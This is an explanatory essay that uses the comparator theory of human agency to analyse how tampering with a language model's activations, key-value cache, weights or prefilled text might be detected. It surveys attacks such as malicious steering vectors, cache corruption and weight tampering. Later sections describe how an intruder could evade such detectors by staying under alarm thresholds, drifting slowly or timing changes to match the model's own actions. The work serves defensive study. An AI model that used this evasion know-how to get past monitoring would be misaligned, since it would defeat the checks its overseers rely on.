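# Agency comparator models as a guide to detecting tampering with model internals

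## What tampering with a model's internals means

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Tampering with its internals means changing the numbers it computes with, whereas most attempts to manipulate a model use the text people type into it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tampered with the internals of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model that anyone can download. They ran the model on requests to talk about bread and on requests to talk about anything, recorded its internal numbers in both cases, and extracted the main direction in which the two sets differed. This gave them a vector, a long list of numbers, that represents bread. They added the vector to the model's internal state while it processed the opening exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model whether anyone had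 injected a concept. They had fixed the words of the opening exchange beforehand, so the transcript was the same with or without the vector. The experiment therefore tested whether the model could detect the injection without any evidence of it in the text.

Most people use language models over the internet, and Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TensorCommitments* that these users see only the final text, with almost no trace of the computation behind it. Rerunning the whole model to check every answer costs too much, so a hardware fault, a misconfigured server or a compromised service could corrupt an answer without anyone noticing. A model that could detect interference with its own workings would therefore be useful. The comparator model, a psychological theory of how people recognise their own actions, may offer some guidance on how a machine could do something similar.

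### How a transformer produces a token

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each. Each vector passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

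The weights are the stored numbers that determine how the network processes its input. Training sets them, and after that they stay the same. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) write in *Where is the Mind?* that processing an eleven-token text means eleven passes through the same weights. Activations are the numbers the network computes during this processing, and they change with every input.

The layers do not replace the vector as it goes by. Each part reads the running vector and adds its own output to it, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, write it out as a sum. If one ignores some rescaling between layers, the residual stream after layer n is

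hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ is the vector for the token itself, and a₁ and m₁ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer 1 added. Adding a bread vector at layer 30 puts one more term into the sum. Every later layer reads a total that includes it and computes its own contribution from that total.

The total in the equation doesn't show which terms produced it, just as 7 could be 3 + 4 or 5 + 2. The later layers therefore get no label showing that a researcher supplied part of their input. If anything downstream detects the tampering, it must do so because the total is unusual for that point in that text.

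One position affects another through attention. Each attention part contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a key and a value for every token. The key works like an index entry, and the value holds the content. For a later token, the head forms a query, matches it against the earlier keys, and draws in the corresponding values in proportion to the match. The software stores the keys and values in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In Llama 3 70B, which is small by current standards, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links through this cache into the token at position 101 (8 heads, 80 layers and 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

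*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues that the cache carries no information beyond the residual stream, since the network computes every key and value from it. But the cache persists after the residual stream is gone, and the bread experiment relied on that. The researchers had stopped adding the vector by the time they asked their question, so its only remaining traces were in the keys and values from the opening exchange.

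### What an intruder could change

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, 2025) uses the term "model tampering attacks" for changes to a model's activations or weights, as opposed to its inputs. If a model has to recognise its own actions, an attacker can also target the text it treats as its own earlier output.

Once someone stops changing a model's activations, the next token's residual stream is free of the change, except for what it reads from the cache. Making the change requires write access to the running computation. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that malicious uses generally need direct access to the inference process (the running of the model) or to its hidden states, and the user of a chat website has neither. But an attacker can get in indirectly, because public platforms host ready-made vectors that operators download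 and load as plug-ins. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) studies how a malicious vector could alter a model's answers while leaving its weights unchanged and its ordinary functions working. The operator then applies the change on the attacker's behalf for as long as the plug-in stays loaded.

Someone who can write to the cache gets a longer-lasting effect from a single change. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, assume an intruder who can alter cached keys during a run but not the prompt or weights. Later steps keep using the altered keys, and in one test a standard question-answering score fell from 77.4 to 7.2. Many servers also share parts of the cache between requests that open with the same text. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), damage to a shared block affects only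 the requests that use it, but lasts until the server clears the block to make room, because normal operation never invalidates it. Attackers would need very different levels of access for different attacks. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) describes one attack that requires a single flipped bit in memory and another that assumes the ability to read and overwrite whole stretches of the cache.

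Altered weights are used to compute every token of every conversation until somebody restores the original file. How easily someone can alter them depends on how the developer released the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and rewrite its weights, whereas the provider of a closed model keeps the file and at most lets customers train the model further through a controlled service. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering, most of them on the weights, on 21 open-weight models. For every model, at least one of the nine raised compliance with harmful requests above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. An intruder can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Tampering with the weights is the most awkward kind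 for a model to detect in itself, because any check it ran would use the same altered weights.

Changing the text takes the least access, since it requires only the ability to send requests. A chat model rereads the conversation whenever it replies, including the turns labeled as its own. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Using the Messages API*, says that these earlier turns need not have come from Claude and that developers can write them. With a prefill, the developer writes the start of the new reply, and the model continues from there. Either kind of insertion affects the model for as long as it stays in the conversation.

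Anthropic has made this harder. Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept a prefill, but later ones return an error. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's servers also check, for its newest models, that nobody has edited the messages before a stored block of the model's reasoning. Anthropic says the purpose is to stop competitors from extracting that reasoning to train their own models.

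Inserted text goes through the same weights as text the model generated, so the difference between them has to lie in the model's probabilities at the previous position. Those probabilities give a word the model generates itself a reasonable chance, but may give an inserted word almost none. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the single word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's output, and in the next turn the model called it an accident.

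### Authorised and unauthorised changes

None of these operations is an attack in itself. Activation steering is the deliberate addition of a vector to a model's activations. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) writes it as H ← H + αv, where H is the residual stream, v is the added vector and α sets the strength. The paper describes steering as a widely used technique for bringing out hidden behaviour in safety tests, and says evaluators usually assume, without stating it, that the model cannot detect the steering. Companies use fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further on new data, to adapt models to their own work. Developers have used prefills for routine purposes such as fixing the format of an answer. In Anthropic's example, the prefill is an unfinished sentence ending at an open bracket, so the model's next token has to be the letter of a multiple-choice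 option.

Such an operation is tampering if it is done without permission. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *tampering* as an "intentional but unauthorized act" that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. Machine-learning researchers often use the word more loosely. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues include accidental tampering, where a developer fine-tunes a model for some harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. NIST's definition excludes this case because the developer was authorized to change the model. It also excludes random hardware faults because they are unintentional.

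It is not always obvious whose permission counts. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would limit its help with developing frontier AI models in a narrow set of cases. The methods would include rewriting prompts and applying steering vectors, and users would not see this happening. The company dropped the plan within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The model's owner had authorised the steering, but the customers whose conversations it would have altered had not.

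The vector is the same list of numbers in all these cases. A detector inside the model could at best report that part of the model's state came from outside the model's own computation. To determine whether the person who added the vector was allowed to do so, the detector would need outside information, such as contracts and access logs.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Suppose researchers run 200 conversations, adding the bread vector in 100 of them and leaving the other 100 clean. The model reports an injection in 40 of the altered conversations and 1 of the clean ones. Its detection rate, the share of altered conversations it reports, is 40%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of clean conversations it wrongly reports, is 1%. The other 60 altered conversations are missed alarms. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that always answered yes would have a perfect detection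 rate. This happened when Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained one model to detect vectors added a quarter of the way up its layers, and it ended up reporting an injection on every clean trial as well.

These invented figures are close to real ones. With the prompt that gave their headline result, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the average probability of a "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. That gap is clear evidence that some signal exists, but the model's answers would make a poor alarm. If, for illustration, someone tampered with one conversation in a thousand, 100 out of 100,000 conversations would be altered. The model would catch about 40 of them, but it would also raise about 800 false alarms among the 99,900 clean ones, so only about one alarm in twenty would be genuine.

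When tampering is rare, whether an alarm is worth acting on depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, and measuring a small rate takes many trials. Lindsey reports that Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time at the best settings, with no false alarms in 100 clean trials. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and at that rate the 20 genuine alarms in the example would be mixed in with some 3,000 false ones. Authorised changes also complicate the count. If an engineer steers the model for a good reason and the model reports it, that is a correct detection, even though the operator may regard it as a nuisance.

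People face a version of this problem whenever they move, and they seem to solve it largely by prediction. When a woman raises her own arm, her brain appears to use a copy of the outgoing command to predict how the movement will feel, and the sensation matches the prediction. If a doctor lifts the arm for her, the sensation comes without a matching prediction, and she experiences the movement as imposed. Psychologists call this matching process a comparator. Some have extended the idea to thoughts, to explain why some patients are convinced that someone else has put thoughts into their minds. Extending it to a neural network is only an analogy, but it suggests looking for something in the model that predicts the model's own next state well enough for a stray "bread" to stand out.

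## The theory of the comparator, and its parts in a neural network

When people move their eyes, the image on the retina shifts, but the room seems to stay still. *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026) credits an early explanation to the nineteenth-century German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz. He argued that the brain uses its command to the eye muscles to predict how the image will shift, then subtracts that shift before the image reaches awareness. When someone gently presses the corner of one eye through the lid, the eyeball moves without a command to its muscles, so the brain has no predicted shift to subtract and the room appears to jump.

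### From eye movements to the sense of agency

Two papers from 1950 proposed a mechanism for this idea. In one, the German biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt twisted a fly's head through 180 degrees, which swapped left and right in its view. Once the fly began to turn, what it saw drove it further round in the same direction. The twist would have made no difference if the fly ignored what it saw while turning. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that the nervous system keeps a copy of each outgoing command, the efference copy, and compares it with the incoming signal. Normally the two cancel, but with the head twisted they added up. In the other paper, the American neuroscientist Roger Sperry, who studied animals with inverted vision, reached much the same idea and called the signal a corollary discharge.

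Most writers now treat "efference copy" and "corollary discharge" as synonyms. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, trace the history of the terms and note one difference: an efference copy had to cancel the incoming signal exactly, whereas a corollary discharge could adjust perception without cancelling anything. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, objected in 1966 that exact cancellation would take implausible precision. It would also remove too much, because if the brain subtracted everything it expected, a person sliding a finger over a smooth table would feel nothing, when in fact people feel a stationary table. MacKay's own scheme compared sensations with the intended state, without using a predicted sensation.

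Prediction came in from research on how people learn to move, some of which used artificial neural networks. In the 1980s and early 1990s this work produced the forward model, which predicts the result of a command, and its mirror image, the inverse model, which finds the command for a wanted result. Daniel Wolpert and colleagues then used forward models to explain how the brain keeps track of a limb before any sensation arrives from it. (The neural network in this story was therefore there before anyone thought of applying the comparator to language models.)

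Psychiatrists had meanwhile started using the efference copy to explain symptoms of schizophrenia. Irwin Feinberg suggested in 1978 that a fault in this copy might leave patients unable to tell their own movements from imposed ones, and Chris Frith built a fuller theory of such symptoms in 1987. In the late 1990s Frith, Wolpert and Sarah-Jayne Blakemore combined the two lines of work, proposing that the prediction the brain uses to control an arm also explains why people can't tickle themselves and why some patients feel that an outside force moves their limbs.

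The explicit claim that the comparator produces the sense of agency, the experience of being the one who causes an action, came later. Christensen and Grünbaum first find it in a 2005 paper by Haggard. The mechanism was thus proposed some fifty years before the theory of agency built on it, and good evidence that it steadies vision is not yet evidence that it produces the sense of agency.

### The loop, step by step

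Suppose a man reaches for a cup. His goal is a bodily state in which his hand is around the cup. The inverse model works backwards from that state to a set of muscle commands. The brain sends the commands to the muscles and keeps a copy of them, called an efference copy. A forward model uses the copy and the arm's current position to predict where the arm will go and how the movement will feel. When the arm moves, the brain compares the prediction with feedback from his skin, joints and eyes.

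*The case for the comparator model* (Carruthers, 2010) counts five kinds of representation in this loop: the goal, the command, the predicted feedback, the actual feedback, and a running estimate of the body's position. The brain needs the estimate because it cannot directly read where a limb is and has to infer this from its commands, predictions and sensations. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains that it needs the prediction because waiting for feedback before correcting an error would be too slow to be safe.

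The man is aware of little of this. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, suggest that people have access to their goals and probably to their predictions, but not to the commands or the constant small adjustments of grip and speed. They also think people stay unaware of the result of the comparison as long as the movement achieves its aim. So a comparator can work in someone who has nothing to report about it. The same could hold for a language model. If it answers "no" when asked whether anyone has injected a concept, something inside it may still have registered the injection.

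The loop involves more than one comparison. Before the arm moves, the brain can compare the predicted state with the desired one and correct a command that would miss. During the movement, it can compare the estimated state with the desired one and keep issuing commands until the two agree. A third comparison, between predicted and actual feedback, also helps control movement because it trains the forward model and separates sensations the man caused from those caused by changes in the outside world. According to the theory, this third comparison also produces the sense of agency.

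A goal and a prediction can fail separately. If the man misjudges the distance and knocks the cup over, he misses his goal, but his hand moved as predicted and he knows that he did it. If someone jogs his elbow and his hand happens to land on the cup, he reaches his goal even though the prediction was wrong.

### The error and its threshold

The comparison that matters for agency fits in one line:

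e = y − f(x, u)

Here x is the body's current state, u is the copy of the command, f is the forward model, y is the actual feedback and e is the error. The significance of an error depends on how large errors usually are, so let σ be their standard deviation when nobody interferes. The comparator signals an outside cause when |e|/σ exceeds some threshold, say 3.

A woman's hand is 5 cm above a table, and she sends a command to raise it by another 10 cm. In this simple case, the forward model only has to add the two numbers, so it predicts 15 cm. Her σ is 0.5 cm. If feedback puts the hand at 15.2 cm, the error is 0.2 cm, or 0.4σ, and the movement counts as her own. If someone pushes the hand up from below and it ends at 18 cm, the error is 3 cm, or 6σ, and the comparator signals an outside cause.

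The threshold sets the balance between missed alarms and false alarms. If her errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm on about one undisturbed movement in 370, but it would catch only about one in six gentle pushes that move the hand by 1 cm. Lowering the threshold to 2 catches half of those pushes but raises the false alarm rate to about one movement in 22. Improving both figures requires a better forward model. If σ fell to 0.25 cm, a threshold of 3 would catch about five in six of the gentle pushes with no more false alarms than before.

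Now suppose something changes the copy of the command from 10 to 13 but leaves the real command alone. The forward model then predicts 18. When the push comes, the woman's hand ends at 18 and the error is zero, so this corrupted reference makes her take the push for her own movement. Without a push, her own movement to 15.2 gives an error of −2.8, more than five times σ, and feels foreign. The error measures the disagreement between two signals but does not indicate which one is wrong.

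Detection also depends on where the copy branches off. Christensen and Grünbaum review studies in which a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, the last stage before the spinal cord, makes a finger move without the dampening of sensation that comes with a voluntary movement. They infer that the brain makes its copy further upstream, perhaps from the goal itself. A command that enters downstream of the branching point should produce a mismatch because it has no copy, but one that enters upstream would be copied, and the comparator would classify it as the person's own.

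### Objections to the comparator as a theory of agency

Christensen and Grünbaum argue that psychologists have applied the comparator mechanism too broadly, though they don't dispute that the brain predicts the feel of its own movements. They separate narrow agency, over a movement of one's own body, from broad agency, over what the movement brings about. The same press of a finger can ring a doorbell or switch on a light, and the motor command doesn't determine which. A driver needs experience of cars to predict that turning a key will make an engine hum after a short delay. A self-contained module that turns commands into expected sensations from the joints is plausible, but one that also covers doorbells and engines is much less so. Defenders can answer that the brain learns separate forward models for separate tools, and Christensen and Grünbaum accept that there is some evidence for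 this from experiments that distort what people see of their movements. They want similar evidence for sounds, touch and more complicated effects before they generalise.

Even for narrow agency, they see a simpler rival to the comparator theory, in which the command alone might produce the feeling of agency, without any comparison. The two theories predict different results when a person has a movement ready and a machine makes it for them, because prediction and feedback then match without a voluntary command. When Christensen and Grünbaum tested this with a mechanical hand, people almost never took the machine's movement for their own. This counts somewhat against the comparator, though the researchers concede that a null result proves little and that slightly wrong timing could have spoiled the illusion. The rival theory is of little use for detecting tampering, because a system that attributed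 to itself every act it had commanded would not detect anything that happened to the command afterwards.

Haggard notes that when people act and get what they expected, the error is zero. It is hard to see how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of having done something, yet people plainly do experience the results of their actions. This is a serious difficulty for a theory of experience, but it hardly affects a theory of detection, because a tamper alarm only has to respond when the error is large.

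Another criticism is that "the sense of agency" covers two things. Matthis Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen argued in 2008 that a feeling of agency comes first, which is automatic and needs no concepts. A judgement of agency may follow, which is a belief about who acted and also draws on background knowledge, such as whether anyone else was in the room. They held that the comparator alone explains neither step. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss restated the case in *The experience of agency* (2013), noting that people sometimes feel in control of movements they never made, for which their brains can have had no detailed prediction, and that events after an action, such as a pleasant or unpleasant outcome, can change how people perceive the action.

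An alternative theory is that people infer afterwards what they did. In the psychologist Daniel Wegner's version, people feel they caused an event if they thought of it beforehand, the event fits the thought, and no other cause is apparent. Synofzik and colleagues reject this as a complete theory too. Such inference is slow and seems to need concepts, yet crickets can distinguish the sounds they make from other sounds.

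### Prediction as one cue among several

Synofzik and colleagues therefore treat the prediction as one cue, which the brain combines with others according to how reliable each is in the situation. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, give the mathematics, which they take from research on perception. If several cues each give an estimate Sᵢ with typical error σᵢ, the best combined estimate is

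S = Σ WᵢSᵢ, where Wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

so that a cue counts for more the less it varies. Suppose the woman's forward model puts her hand at 15 cm with a σ of 0.5, while her eyes, in poor light, put it at 18 cm with a σ of 1. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 15.6 cm. If her forward model became unreliable, with a σ of 2, the weights would swap and the estimate would rise to 17.4. She would believe her eyes.

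For agency itself Moore and Fletcher use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. With m for the cue from the motor system and s for the cue from the senses,

P(own | m, s) = P(m | own) × P(s | own) × P(own) / P(m, s)

P(own) is the person's belief, before either cue arrived, that the act was hers. If she began with even odds, and the motor cue is nine times more likely when the act is hers while the sensory cue is three times more likely when it isn't, the combined odds are three to one that she did it. Moore and Fletcher point out that multiplying the cues assumes they are independent, which need not be true. It may well be false in a machine under attack, where a single injected vector could disturb two internal cues at once. Treating those cues as independent would then overstate the evidence.

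Carruthers defends the plain comparator against most of the counterexamples. Some critics point out that people feel in control of movements without being aware of their exact course. Carruthers replies that the model doesn't require awareness, only that the brain represent the feedback and use it in the comparison. Other critics cite patients who have lost the sense of touch and of limb position and still feel they control their bodies. These patients get visual feedback by watching their movements, and the little evidence available suggests they feel no agency over gestures they can't see.

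Carruthers's most relevant answer here concerns studies in which people felt they controlled movements they never made. In those studies, people heard or saw a hint of what was about to happen. Carruthers takes up a suggestion that the hint stands in for the prediction, and that the comparator then finds a match in the usual way. If so, an ordinary hint had the same effect as the altered copy in the example of the pushed hand, because it gave the comparator a planted reference that led people to claim an act that wasn't theirs.

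Carruthers admits that each defence needs its own adjustment, and that the original model does not predict which adjustment a case will need. He still prefers the comparator model because a single clear case of agency without any comparison would refute it. He argues that no result could refute the weighting account, since its supporters can always give an inconvenient cue a weight of zero. That objection is fair against a theory that chooses its weights after seeing the results, but weaker against the formula Moore and Fletcher use, where the weights follow from reliabilities that experimenters can measure or change. Moore and Fletcher proposed varying the reliability of two agency cues separately, and conceded in 2012 that the existing evidence was indirect. In a later paper, Carruthers noted growing unease about the comparator model in the literature.

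A newer challenge drops the forward model. In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) argue, much as MacKay might have, that people compare what happened with what they wanted. When the experimenters gave false feedback about whether a hidden hand had hit its target, people's ratings of control followed the reported hit or miss and hardly depended on where the hand had gone. Schreiner and colleagues allow that a habit of taking credit for success would produce the same pattern. Under either explanation, a check against goals would miss any interference that leads to the wanted result.

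So it is doubtful that one subtraction produces the human sense of agency. The subtraction may still be a good way for an engineer to detect interference, even if people's feelings of control come largely from other sources.

### What could play each part in a transformer

None of these psychologists writes about transformers, so any match between the parts of the comparator and the parts of a transformer is an inference from how the two systems work. The match also depends on which loop one picks. One loop runs through the text, where the software samples a token and feeds it back into the network. One can also treat a stretch of layers as a loop, with the state at an early layer as the command and the state at a later layer as the result. The layer numbers in the table are only examples.

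| Part | In a person | In the loop through the text | In a stretch of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hand around the cup | Whatever the activations carry about what comes next in the reply | No clear counterpart |
| Command | Signals to the muscles | Probabilities for the next token | Residual stream after layer 20 |
| Efference copy | Copy kept in the brain | Keys and values stored at that position | Saved copy of that residual stream |
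| Prediction | Expected position and feel | Probability each token had before the draw | Estimate of the stream after layer 40, from an added network |
| Feedback | Sensations | The token that actually stands in the text | The actual stream after layer 40 |
| Usual noise | Variation in muscles and nerves | The random draw | Mistakes of the added network |
| Comparator | Unknown circuit | Later attention heads and layers, if the model has learned to compare | A separate program |

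The loop through the text is closer to the human case, because something outside the network comes between the command and its result. Usually that is the random draw, but it can also be a developer who supplies a prefill. The error in this loop is surprise, measured in bits as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the token beforehand. A token with a probability of one in four carries 2 bits of surprise, and one with a probability of one in a million carries about 20. As with the hand, the raw figure has to be compared with what is normal in the context. Several bits are normal where dozens of words would do equally well, but would be odd in the middle of a well-known phrase.

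The efference copy is the weakest entry in the table. The brain's copy seems to exist for prediction, while the keys and values serve attention. In the bread experiment, the keys and values also carried traces of the injected vector, so a later layer that read them to recover what the model had been about to say would find bread there, as if it had not been injected.

Whether a model has a comparator is uncertain for a different reason. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting text and doesn't directly reward it for checking whether the text or the activations came from the model itself. A circuit that does this might still develop if it helped with prediction, or if later training on the model's own replies made it useful. Experiments are needed to find out whether one has.

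### Three designs for a check

The theory suggests three ways to build a check on purpose, and engineers have tried relatives of all of them.

One is to predict later activations from earlier ones. An engineer records the residual stream after layers 20 and 40 on a large amount of clean text and trains a small network f to predict the later state from the earlier one. In use, the program computes e = y − f(x), where x and y are the actual states after layers 20 and 40. No separate u is needed, because the early state is the command. Since e is now a list of thousands of numbers, |e|/σ becomes

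d² = eᵀΣ⁻¹e

where Σ records how the errors vary, and vary together, on clean text. The formula does for many directions what dividing by σ did for one, so a small error in a direction that is normally quiet counts for more than a large one in a direction that is always noisy.

A vector added at layer 30 enters between the two readings, so it should show up as a mismatch. A vector added at layer 10 changes both readings, and the predictor predicts the consequences of the altered state. Detecting that vector would require a different test, one that checks whether the state at layer 20 was itself unusual. The predictor must also use much less compute than the twenty layers it imitates, or there is little point in having it, but a predictor that uses less compute makes larger errors, which can make a weak injection hard to detect.

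Another design compares a stored intention with the output. Before a model writes a reply, it or the software around it records what it is about to say, perhaps as a short plan or a saved set of activations. A program then checks the finished text against the record. This applies MacKay's and Schreiner's comparison to text. It suits prefills well, because a developer who writes words into a reply doesn't change the earlier record. It would also catch steering that starts after the record is made and moves the reply off its subject. It would miss tampering that had already shaped the intention or that left the reply consistent with it. Plans are also imprecise, so hundreds of different replies could carry out an intention to recommend a restaurant, including one in which an intruder has picked the restaurant.

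The remaining design keeps the reference outside the model. The owner computes a fingerprint of the weights while they are known to be good, stores it somewhere the model's servers can't write to, and compares it from time to time with a fresh one. The fingerprint can be a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the whole file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. This design is very different from an efference copy. It has no forward model and almost no noise, so σ is practically zero and any difference raises an alarm. But a fingerprint of the weights can't detect a vector that someone adds during a conversation, or a backdoor that was already in the weights when the owner took the fingerprint.

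An outside reference has an advantage in detecting tampering with the weights because it doesn't run on the altered weights. A trained predictor is safer if it runs as a separate program on a separate machine, but that makes it an outside reference too.

### Where the analogy with the brain breaks down

The woman who raised her hand can't go back to the same instant, with her muscles in the same condition, and send the command again to see where the hand goes, so her brain has to predict the result. A computer can do something very close to repeating the command. Given the same weights and the same text, a transformer computes the same activations, apart from tiny differences that arise when hardware adds rounded numbers in a different order. The software draws tokens at random, but a checker can feed in the tokens it actually chose and compare the probabilities. A network is its own best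 possible forward model, so a checker with a second, clean copy may not need a prediction.

Rerunning every reply takes a lot of compute, but rerunning a random sample takes far less. If an operator reruns one reply in a hundred on a clean machine and an intruder has altered all of them, the chance that 500 replies go by without a check is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the intruder alters just one reply, the chance of checking it is 1%. Random reruns therefore work well against broad, lasting tampering but badly against a single targeted change, for which a low-compute predictor that checks every token is still useful. The rerun also has to start from the original text, because reusing stored keys and values to save time may carry over any tampering with them.

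The brain's comparator also has an easier task. It has to cope with noisy nerves, tired muscles and the occasional shove, but not with deliberate deception. Haggard describes the efference copy and the feedback from the limbs as fundamentally private. In a person they are, because someone who jogs an elbow can't also change the copy of the command. In a computer both signals are numbers in memory, and an intruder with enough access can write to either. In the example of the pushed hand, ordinary noise would produce an error as large as six σ about twice in a billion movements, but someone who can change the copy from 10 to 13 can hide a push of that size every time.

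An intruder can also avoid the alarm without editing the copy. With a threshold of 3 and a σ of 0.5 cm, a steady push of 1 cm stays below the threshold most of the time, and in a machine the intruder could keep it up indefinitely. Comparators also learn, which makes the problem worse. Blakemore and colleagues use this learning to explain why some people who have lost an arm can move their phantom arm at first but not later. The commands go out, no arm moves, and the forward model gradually learns to predict no movement. This helps a living body keep up with change, but a detector that kept retraining on recent activations would adapt in the same way, and an intruder who increased the strength of a vector slowly enough could train it to predict the tampered activations. Freezing the detector prevents this, but then every authorised update to the model looks like an attack until someone retrains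 the detector.

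## Experiments on people's sense of agency

Nobody can read the prediction error directly from a person's brain, so psychologists test the comparator indirectly. Most of their experiments measure how strong a self-produced sensation feels, or give people false feedback about their own movements. Surgeons have also stimulated the brains of awake patients and asked them what they felt, which is the closest human equivalent to altering a network's activations.

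### Tickling and pressing

Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, had people tickle themselves using two robots. Participants moved one robot's arm with the left hand, and the second robot copied the movement and stroked the right palm with a piece of foam. They rated this as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the same stroke from a robot acting alone. The researchers also delayed the foam's movement by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or changed its direction relative to the left hand's movement. The longer the delay and the larger the change of direction, the more the foam tickled. Blakemore and colleagues proposed that the tickle grows in proportion to the prediction error, which would make it a rough measure of the comparator's output.

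Psychologists call the weakening of self-made sensations attenuation. *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* (2025), a review of research on tickling, reports that 98% of people show it for touch. It is less clear how exact the prediction has to be. In *Attenuated self-tickle sensation even under trajectory perturbation*, Van Doorn, Hohwy and colleagues (2015) found that self-made touch still felt weak when they altered its path, contrary to the 1999 result. In another of Van Doorn's experiments, described in Discover's *Why We Can't Tickle Ourselves*, participants wore goggles that showed the view from a camera on the experimenter's head. They came to feel that the experimenter was doing the tickling, but their own touch still didn't tickle. So a touch can be attenuated even when the person experiences it as somebody else's.

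*The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* (2022) reports that when people touched themselves while someone else tickled them, the other person's tickling felt weaker too. A comparator that subtracted only the predicted touch would have left the tickling at full strength, so the brain may reduce all touch sensation while people touch themselves. An intruder could easily fool a tamper detector that worked this way by making a change while the system was acting.

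*Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) measured attenuation in newtons, which is less vague than ratings of ticklishness. Six pairs of people took turns pressing on each other's fingers, and the researchers told each person to use the same force they had just felt. A motor started the exchange with a push of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of five sheets of paper. The force rose by an average of 38% a turn, and after eight turns it had risen by 3.2 newtons.

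Another 12 people took a test alone. A motor pressed on their left index finger, and they then tried to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with their right index finger. They pressed much too hard, and Shergill and colleagues concluded that a self-made force feels only about half as strong as an outside force of the same size. They came much closer when they used a joystick to control the motor, so they hadn't simply forgotten or misjudged the original force.

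Shergill and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence for Sensory Prediction Deficits in Schizophrenia*, gave this task to 20 people with schizophrenia and 20 without, and left out one person from each group who seemed not to have understood it. They expected the patients to do better, because a faulty prediction would remove less of the sensation, and the patients did. They measured attenuation as the excess force divided by the force people applied. It was 27.5% in the patients and 43.5% in the others, so to match a push of 2 newtons, a typical patient pressed with about 2.8 newtons and a typical healthy person with about 3.5. The groups did equally well with the joystick.

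Inattention or low motivation would normally make people less accurate, so they do not easily explain why the patients were more accurate. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (2025) also describes weaker attenuation in schizophrenia. Still, the 2005 experiment compared only 19 patients with 19 controls, and the difference was statistically significant by only a small margin. All but one of the patients took antipsychotic drugs, although the researchers found no link between dose and attenuation.

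It is also unclear whether the patients' predictions were faulty. *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control* (2026), a review, describes a rival account in which patients give too much weight to their senses, which would reduce attenuation even if their predictions were sound. The task also didn't require patients to say who was pressing, and someone can feel a push at full strength without believing that another person made it.

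### Prediction or afterthought

Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006), in *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, found evidence that people feel their own touch as weaker because they predict it, rather than because they discount it after working out that they caused it. In their experiment, one finger unexpectedly missed the other. The finger that should have felt the contact still received a tap, and the tap still felt weaker, although the person had not touched anything. The attenuation disappears if people deliberately stop the moving hand short, as *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception* (2024) explains. *Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch* (2023) cites another experiment, in which attenuation occurred when people moved their own hand to make the touch, but not when the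 movement was passive.

This is good evidence that a prediction made from the command causes the attenuation. It also shows a weakness in the mechanism. When the finger missed, a machine alone produced the tap, but people still attenuated it because it arrived when and where they expected to touch themselves. Similarly, an intruder who knew what a system was about to do could time a change to coincide with that action and cause a missed alarm.

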